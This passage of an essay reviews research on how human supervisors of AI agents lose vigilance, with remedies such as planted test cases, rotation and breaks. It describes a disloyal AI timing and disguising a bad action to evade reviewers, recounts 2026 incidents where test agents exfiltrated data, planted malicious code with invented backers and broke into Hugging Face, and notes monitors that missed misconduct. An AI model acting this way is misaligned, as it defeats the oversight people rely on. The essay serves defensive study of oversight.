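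The effect in working life is probably smaller than the published estimates. Less precise studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Few working reviewers get such prompt feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with it may exaggerate the effect.

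Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), argued that people get used to answering "no" and answer too fast. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied two years later that people still missed many rare targets in simulated luggage even when they could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches with targets in 10 and 50 per cent of trials and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention, which a chance to correct answers would do little to fix.

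Some evidence comes from real breast-cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but only about 1 per cent of all cases in the workload did. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

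False alarms were less common in the clinic (20 per cent) than in the laboratory (27 per cent), although the difference could be due to chance. A stricter criterion can't easily explain the whole result, because by the arithmetic of the earlier example, a shift that cut false alarms from 27 to 20 per cent would raise misses from 12 per cent to only about 17, well short of the 30 per cent seen in the clinic. Lapses of attention may have contributed, and so may other differences between a clinic and a test. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change the frequency of cancer while keeping everything else the same.

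People may also be good at finding common targets and poor at finding rare ones in the same search. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of Airport Scanner, a phone game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches ordinary faults every day could therefore be poor at catching a kind that appears once a year.

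### When being strict makes sense

Becoming stricter about rare events is usually sensible. As Evans and colleagues point out, someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer probably hasn't. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should flag an action when the evidence is at least k times as likely to come from a bad action as from a good one, where

k = (good actions / bad actions) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss)

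The rarer bad actions are, the higher k is. In the example, there are 999 good actions for every bad one, so the strict criterion is best if a miss is about 40 times as bad as a false flag, and the lenient one is best if a miss is about 590 times as bad. If each false flag wastes ten minutes, the strict criterion suits mistakes that take about seven hours to put right, and the lenient one suits mistakes that take about two and a half working weeks.

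If any one of the ten bad actions would be a catastrophe, even the lenient reviewer flags far too few actions. Assuming that misses are independent, the lenient reviewer has a 65 per cent chance of missing at least one of the ten, and the strict reviewer has a 99 per cent chance. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, a reviewer would have to catch 99.9 per cent of bad actions and, with the same sensitivity, would also flag more than half of the good ones. Reviewers have little everyday reason to flag so many, because colleagues complain about false flags, while a miss may go unnoticed for years.

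More reliable machines only partly solve the problem. Suppose bad actions became ten times rarer and a miss was still 40 times as bad as a false flag. The best criterion for flagging an action would rise again, and the reviewer would miss about two thirds of the bad actions instead of about a third. In every 10,000 actions, about 0.7 bad ones would get through, compared with 3.6 before. Safety would improve about fivefold rather than tenfold, because the human reviewer would contribute much less to it.

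### Learning not to look

A machine's good record can also lead people to check it less, which is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effects on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when that system failed. For some people, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

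After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had a constant level of reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported that people caught an average of 33 per cent of failures when reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. Some of the constant systems had low reliability throughout, so people may relax when a machine behaves steadily, even if it isn't very good.

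When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They were evidently able to see the failures, but when they had other work, they focused on the tasks the machine wasn't doing for them. The drop in attention may therefore not apply to a principal with nothing else to do, though few people in charge are in that position.

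Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Experienced air traffic controllers, for example, were better at detecting a conflict between aircraft when they worked by hand than when an automatic aid failed to point it out. The review also covers automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong suggestion over other available evidence. The two problems overlap, because someone who doesn't look at the other evidence can't weigh it against the suggestion.

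AI users describe a similar habit in interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Some stopped checking on purpose, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. Checking may also become harder to resume over time, because people lose skills when a machine does the work for them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her point to AI agents.

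### Trust that the record supports

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a full check takes an hour and always finds a fault if there is one. If one action in 1,000 is bad, finding each fault takes 1,000 hours on average. That is far too long to spend on a fault that someone could repair in a day, but worth spending on one that could give a corrupt agent control of the whole system. A person's trust is well founded if they check as often as the machine's record, the stakes and the effort of checking warrant, and complacent if they check less.

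Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency in 2000, arguing that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency on its own. A person who divided attention perfectly among several instruments would seldom look at a very reliable one, and would therefore miss some of its failures. To identify complacency, researchers need to know how often the person should have looked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to settle this in 2008 by working out beforehand which readings people needed to verify an automatic diagnosis. People tended to look at fewer than that, so some complacency remains even by this stricter test.

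Well-founded trust also requires that the machine's future actions resemble its past ones. This is often a fair assumption about a faulty machine, but a bad one about a disloyal machine. Suppose the principal thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a new machine has a fault that spoils one action in 1,000 at random, and a 1 per cent chance that it is disloyal and waiting for a good moment to act. The machine then performs 10,000 actions perfectly. A machine with the fault would manage this about once in 22,000 attempts, so the principal can practically rule the fault out. A disloyal machine that was still waiting would always produce the same record, so the chance of disloyalty is still about 1 per cent.

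The machine's record would be better evidence of its loyalty if it included occasions when a disloyal machine would have thought it safe to act. Bostrom's simulated conspiracies are meant to create such occasions, but they work only if the machine believes they are real.

A disloyal machine can also wait to act until the principal is busy with other work, which is when Parasuraman and colleagues found that monitoring suffered. It can then disguise its one bad action as an ordinary one. If this disguise reduced d′ for that action from 2.93 to 1, the lenient reviewer would catch it 26 per cent of the time, and the strict reviewer, who has learned over years not to waste time on false flags, would catch it about 6 per cent.

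## How people supervise today's AI systems as trust grows

Programmers were the first people to supervise AI agents in large numbers, so much of the evidence from everyday work comes from them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approval, which let it act without asking, and could interrupt it at any point.

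Among people who had used an AI agent for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran on full auto-approval, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the agent's work from one request until it next stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced people interrupted about 9 per cent.

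### Less watching or better watching

The rise in auto-approval looks like the complacency that psychologists have found in people who monitor reliable machines, but Anthropic interprets it, together with the rise in interruptions, as a change in how people supervise. Users who approve every action in advance rarely need to interrupt, so interruptions increase when they let the agent run and watch it instead. On this view, experienced users still supervise, but they save their attention for the moments that need it.

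The interruptions are weaker evidence for this than they look. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one.

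The interruption rate per turn also depends on how many actions a turn contains. Suppose a user has a 0.5 per cent chance of interrupting at each action. With 10 actions in a turn, the user interrupts about 5 per cent of turns, and with 19 actions about 9 per cent. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, the rate could rise as much as Anthropic found even if nobody watched more closely. Anthropic suggests that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

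Fewer interventions don't prove neglect. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff intervened less, going from 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. The agent also does some of the supervising. On complex tasks, it stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. It is reasonable to watch a careful agent less, though a disloyal agent could choose not to ask.

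To decide between the two readings, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions users let through. The interruption rate would be the same whether experienced users stopped nine harmful actions and missed one, which would be excellent supervision, or stopped nine and missed ninety, which would be poor.

Most mistakes in this kind of work are easy to fix. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers run, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. People can also check a program by running it. Anthropic warns that supervision may change more slowly or in a different way in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

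### The same people or different ones

Anthropic's curves may not show any individual's trust growing. They group users by number of sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report following the same people from their first session to their 750th. Casual users seldom get that far, so the people who do may have been different from the start.

Suppose there are two kinds of user: cautious ones, who auto-approve 10 per cent of their sessions, and relaxed ones, who auto-approve 50 per cent. Neither kind ever changes. If three quarters of new users are cautious, their average is 20 per cent. If most of the cautious users then stop using the agent, so that three quarters of the people who reach 750 sessions are relaxed, the average there is 40 per cent. This increase is close to what Anthropic found, but it occurs without anyone coming to trust the agent more.

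Anthropic could test this because it can link one user's sessions. Outside researchers can't do so with the data they have received. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), three research groups each received summaries of a separate random sample of conversations. The company would revisit its privacy assessment if it supported research that follows people over time.

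### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent, but the two figures may cover different users. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't establish that. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9 per cent.

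Users did reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. A plan is a single decision that the user probably has views on, whereas permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic check, an AI classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The published totals give the following breakdown:

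| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automatic check caught 89.0 per cent. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the share caught only to 89.6 per cent, because testers refused just 5 per cent of the commands that the check let through, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. A human and a machine can evidently make correlated errors, which also weaken panels of AI judges.

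The catch rate was more likely this low because many testers weren't really reading than because they had a strict criterion for refusing. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.93, could refuse just 3 per cent of harmless requests and still catch about 85 per cent of dangerous ones.

Testers also caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. If the timing was random, the drop is good evidence that people become less careful within hours. But Anthropic doesn't say how it set the timing, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

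The testers had none of their own work to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, since it made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users that month. In an earlier, more guarded post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17 per cent of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted in employees' real sessions, and called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people are that careful.

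It also changes how the February curves can be interpreted. If manual approval was catching few dangerous actions, experienced users who gave it up may have lost little protection. Later data can't simply extend those curves, because the new default will lead to more sessions without manual approval whether or not users' trust has grown.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews about unchecked AI work with an experiment that tested the same 36 people in two rounds. In each round, an AI agent wrote programs for three short tasks. One program was correct, one openly failed its tests, and one passed them but contained a hidden defect. In a billing task, for example, the defective program ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund could have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

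Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 per cent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 per cent) in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds, doing something beyond running the supplied tests in about nine tasks out of ten, but more of them recognised the defect in the second round. This supports the hopeful reading of Anthropic's data, because the same people became better supervisors.

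But they had help that supervisors rarely get. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, and some participants concluded there might be a trap. Four of the six tasks also began with faulty code, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the hidden defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally called themselves thorough did not measurably check more than others. But the 16 participants who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point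 more thorough on the task where they caught it.

A visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct piece of code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the real drop could be much smaller. Even a smaller drop would be a problem for a principal whose machines succeed thousands of times between failures.

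People with stronger Python skills tended to catch more defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This comparison between people doesn't support the idea that regular users of agents are either better or worse at catching defects than newcomers.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

Medical researchers can choose cases with an established diagnosis and decide in advance when the AI will be wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while those from a deliberately biased model, which for instance favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, lowered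 it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the patient's X-ray had influenced the biased model made little difference.

On these figures, the AI's advice would help on average as long as it was biased in fewer than about one in five cases. A hospital could therefore be right to use the AI even though its clinicians are bad at catching the AI's mistakes.

General training in AI may not stop people from relying on faulty advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of such training. Each doctor worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group was offered sound advice on every case, while the other was offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six. The group offered sound advice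 scored 85 per cent on average, and the other group scored 73 per cent.

Both trials measured how doctors respond to wrong advice over a few cases, but neither followed the doctors through months of good advice to see whether they became easier to mislead.

### A month behind the wheel

Studies of drivers come closer to that, because researchers have filmed the same people for weeks. Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance from the one in front, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Volvo that could keep itself centred in its lane. After a month with this feature, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

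This change occurred within individual drivers, in the direction that fading vigilance predicts. But there were only ten drivers, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still see the lorry ahead. More reassuringly, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) found that Tesla owners used the system for about a third of their miles and seemed to stay alert enough to take over in difficult situations. But a car that often needs help gives its driver more reason to watch than a better car would.

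Drivers can also learn to satisfy an attention check without staying attentive. In a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond quickly to the car's attention reminders, but in the seconds around each reminder they more often did other things and looked away from the road.

### When radiologists did better with AI

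The best evidence on the other side comes from Sweden, where researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, a program first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those with high scores. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, although chance could account for that difference. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent.

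Radiologists can show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 of them to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They graded about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made 12 of their 40 test suggestions wrong, whereas the Swedish program was good enough that following it usually helped. The human's job also differed. In Sweden, a radiologist looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back, and the score mainly determined which images a second radiologist also read. Cancer was much more common among images with a score of 10 than in screening as a whole, so the radiologists who read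 those images were not looking for something very rare.

The trial measured what the radiologists and the program found together, so its results could have been good even if the radiologists had always followed the program, as long as the program was right more often than they were. Automation bias would be easiest to see in the cancers that the program scored low, where a single radiologist read the scan knowing the score. The overall percentages don't separate those cases, but they do include many of the cancers that everyone missed, because doctors found those cancers later, when they caused symptoms.

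### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

People may never discover an AI agent's misconduct in that way. In 2026, models being tested at several organisations took unauthorised action against real people or companies, and these actions went undiscovered for between a few days and seven months.

The quickest response was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access for a test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the misconduct began on 25 July. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alarm came from general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it,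 but the project's human maintainer refused the code.

Anthropic took far longer to discover its incidents. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. In August, a second search found a fourth case, from January, that the first had missed, and Anthropic added it in September.

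Fading attention played no part in these cases, because nobody was following the tests live. A person also could not have done the later search alone. The first search covered 141,006 runs, and reading each for one minute would have taken 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Anthropic used AI agents instead. AI reviewers can also miss things. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that read a model's reasoning missed the case Anthropic considered most worrying because they, like the model, concluded that it was in a simulation.

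OpenAI staff saw warning signs, but testing continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages through a shared software store and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why in its account of that day. After the store crashed on 4 July, the company found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response had not understood what the messages meant.

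Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, Tom's Hardware reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day, about eight weeks after the first sighting. Dissanayake and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale in the programming experiment, where participants in five tasks produced output that exposed the hidden defect but did not recognise it.

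The three organisations do not say in their accounts how closely staff had watched earlier tests, so it is unclear whether supervision had slackened as the models earned trust. AISI comes closest to describing such a change. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Such a decision stays in force until somebody reopens it, even if everyone involved is paying attention to their own work.

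## Ways to protect the supervisor's attention

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026 and updated on 2 November, shows how much work a human supervisor may now face. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Between July and September, the average amount of code added per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If reviewing one engineer's daily output took an hour in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours at the same reading speed. A reviewer with eight hours would get through less than 18 per cent of it, and one with a single hour would get through about 2 per cent.

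The work worth checking has probably grown less than the amount of code, because much of the code may be routine and automatic tests catch many faults. But human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by the middle of the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The prospectus adds that development could accelerate sharply before the company notices, because its data on the pace arrive late. Anthropic doesn't expect that it could safely let Claude build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

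### Attention as a budget

A common safeguard is to make an agent pause before a risky action and ask a person. In the model described by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the person gets tired. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, escalates those that reach a threshold and approves the rest. A fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Once the reviewer has handled C cases, each further case lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, until only 20 per cent is left:

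r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases so far. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, half by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which a random 10 are dangerous. The guard is decent but imperfect, so a lower threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions along with many harmless ones. The numbers in the middle column below are invented, and those in the last column are calculated from Turan's formula with C = 25.

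| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

Escalating everything catches barely more than escalating ten actions, because the reviewer spends most of the day too tired to notice much.

The loss depends on the order the cases arrive in. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, the extra ones would come last and couldn't take attention away from anything more important, so escalating more would never reduce the number caught. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all of it for review together, which would make this ordering easier. This suits changes to a program that nobody is using yet, but not an action that takes effect immediately.

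Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to classify. For reviewers with capacities of 10, 25 and 50 cases, the safest escalation rates were 64, 64 and 72 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the safest rate let through 42 per cent of the dangerous actions, while escalating everything let through 57 per cent. When Turan left fatigue out and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy by that measure was to escalate almost everything.

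These results come from a simulation, not from trials with people, and Turan says that the shape of the curve follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best rates are also a poor guide to everyday work, because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, whereas nearly all requests in a normal working day are harmless. The model also leaves out the tendency to miss rare targets. Including it would increase the damage from harmless escalations, since each one makes dangerous actions a smaller share of what reviewers see.

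Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious one called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Setting the escalation threshold therefore means deciding how much risk to accept as well as how to use the reviewer's time, and a principal who lets the machines set it lets them make both decisions.

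### When less oversight is safe

An agent that can tell when a decision is beyond its ability could save its supervisor a lot of attention by asking for help only then. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyzes when a human can safely accept this arrangement. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

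Their main result applies to what mathematicians call a potential game. The value of the game to each side then splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the side's own behaviour can't affect:

V(agent) = Φ + U(agent),  V(human) = Φ + U(human)

Suppose the agent stops asking in some situation and is better off for it. The private part of its payoff depends only on what the human does, so that part hasn't changed and the gain must have come from Φ. The human gets the same gain from Φ. The private part of the human's payoff may also have changed, but Overman and Bayati assume that it doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. Under that assumption, more autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human.

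The assumption fails if being asked is itself good for the human supervisor, for example because it keeps them alert or well practiced.

A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human identical rewards, though this is unsurprising, since what is good for one is then good for the other. The more useful result for this case is that, if any safe division of labour exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight further alone without giving up safety. Small differences in what the two sides want can matter a great deal. If each side's reward departs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much the future counts. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the bound is 40. For comparison, the penalties in one experiment were 50 for a disaster and 0.1 for asking a question.

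In that experiment, an agent had to cross a grid where lava had appeared since its training. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so each intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. After training, the pair avoided the lava every time, with the overseer intervening at about 28 per cent of steps. This supports the suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* that weaker supervisors could still prevent disasters.

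Overman and Bayati also tested the method on office-style tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked the human 99.4 per cent of the time at risky points and 3.9 per cent at safe ones. But a second language model played the human in this test, and it doesn't get bored as a person can. In every version, the human has no way to override an agent that acts alone, so the guarantee covers only agents that defer voluntarily.

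### Planted test cases

Mitchell and colleagues have collected many ways to keep a human attentive when they still have to look at a long stream of mostly harmless actions, but they give no measurements of how well these work. Much of the evidence comes from older research on airports and aircraft.

Airport X-ray machines can project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags. A screener who reports one learns straight away that it was fictional. These images make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and let supervisors see who is missing threats. In laboratory searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did help. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for deciding whether to report a target, even when targets were rare again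 and the feedback had stopped.

Planted cases can also increase false alarms. The earlier reviewer, with a d′ of 2.93, 10 bad actions in 10,000 and a miss 40 times as bad as a false flag, did best with a strict criterion that caught 6.4 of the ten. If the organisation adds 200 planted cases and the reviewer takes missing one as seriously as missing a real one, the best criterion becomes much more lenient. The reviewer then catches 9.2 of the ten real bad actions but flags about 640 harmless ones instead of 50. At ten minutes per flag, each extra bad action caught takes about 35 more hours of checking. That is a waste if a typical miss takes seven hours to put right, but worthwhile if a miss could let a corrupt agent take over the system.

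Planted cases are also the quickest way to learn how good a reviewer is. If one in 1,000 actions is bad, someone who reviews 200 a day sees a bad one about once a week. Adding four planted cases a day gives the organisation a hundred results in five weeks. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands used planted cases once, and found a problem that years of approval statistics could have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues propose using them routinely and responding to a missed case with a break, a change of task or retraining.

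An easier measure is to record how long people spend on each review. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when the work gets more complex, the reviewers may have stopped reading. But this is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the window open without reading.

### Judging first and working by hand

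An organisation can make supervisors record their own view before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer doesn't sway them. This also leaves a record of how often the two differ. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people stop and think in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations of the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to remove those designs.

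The larger drawback is the time required, since forming a view may mean doing much of the work. With 45 times as much code, nobody could do this for more than a small sample. But even a principal who can't assess the next enhancement unaided can write down, before seeing the machine's recommendation, what evidence would justify approving it. Changing that standard afterwards would at least require a conscious decision.

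Doing the machine's task by hand from time to time can restore a supervisor's attention, even after the machine takes over again. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) tested this in a flight simulation like that of the 1993 complacency study, with the engine instruments automated. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. The manual period helped about equally whether everyone took over on schedule or only those who had been monitoring badly did.

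Doing the work by hand for ten minutes in every ninety sacrifices little output when a person can do the job nearly as well as the machine. But an engineer whose output is 45 times what it used to be loses nearly a tenth of that output by writing code by hand for a tenth of the time. A principal can't take over work that no human can do, so this remedy is available only at the lowest levels of a chain. Even there, it may do more to preserve skill than attention.

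### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

Breaks treat only fatigue, but they have the oldest evidence behind them. In Mackworth's clock test, half an hour's rest fully restored the volunteers' performance. European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing.

Rotating reviewers can add capacity as well as rest. In the example above, two people sharing the 50 escalated actions would each stay within their limit of 25 and together catch all nine dangerous ones, compared with 7.8 for one person. To keep up with 45 times as much work, an organisation would need about 45 times as many reviewers. Each handover also loses some of the previous reviewer's context, which makes it harder to spot danger that lies in a combination of actions spread over several days. A principal can share the reading more easily than the final authority, because giving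 more people the power to approve would change who is in charge.

Adding a second supervisor may not reduce the number of bad actions missed. If each person caught 64 per cent of them and their misses were independent, together they would catch 87 per cent. But when Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested students in a simulated cockpit, pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. A study of professional aircrews the following year also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

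Training did little better. In the student experiment, teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events the automation hadn't reported. With the professional crews, neither training nor on-screen reminders to verify had any effect.

The members of these crews shared a cockpit and watched the same automation, so they could easily make the same mistake. Two radiologists who read a scan separately have less opportunity to do so. The experiments are therefore evidence against adding a second person to the same screen, but not against second opinions in general. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they work from different evidence and don't know what the first decided.

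### Answering for the result

In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. But in a similar study of professional pilots two years earlier, Mosier and colleagues had found that imposing accountability made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that conscientious people check more.

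Reviewers' incentives also affect how carefully they check. They will flag nearly everything to protect themselves if an organisation punishes only misses, and approve nearly everything if it rewards output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the machine's work is approved. Most programmers who supervise coding agents do benefit, because the agent is doing their own work.

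Accountability also requires someone who can discover the mistake later. When the principal is at the top of the chain, only a court, a legislature or the public could do this, and they would depend on the same machines for much of their information.

### When the subordinate can recognise a test

Most of these remedies were designed for faulty machines, which don't change their behaviour to suit the check as a disloyal machine might. Planted cases are the most vulnerable to this, even if they are kept secret from the machine, because it can always tell which actions are its own. In the earlier example, a good disguise cut a lenient reviewer's chance of catching a bad action from 90 per cent to 26 per cent. If the machine disguised its own bad action that well and the planted ones were ordinary, the reviewer would still score 90 per cent in every test but have only a 26 per cent chance of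 catching the machine's own action.

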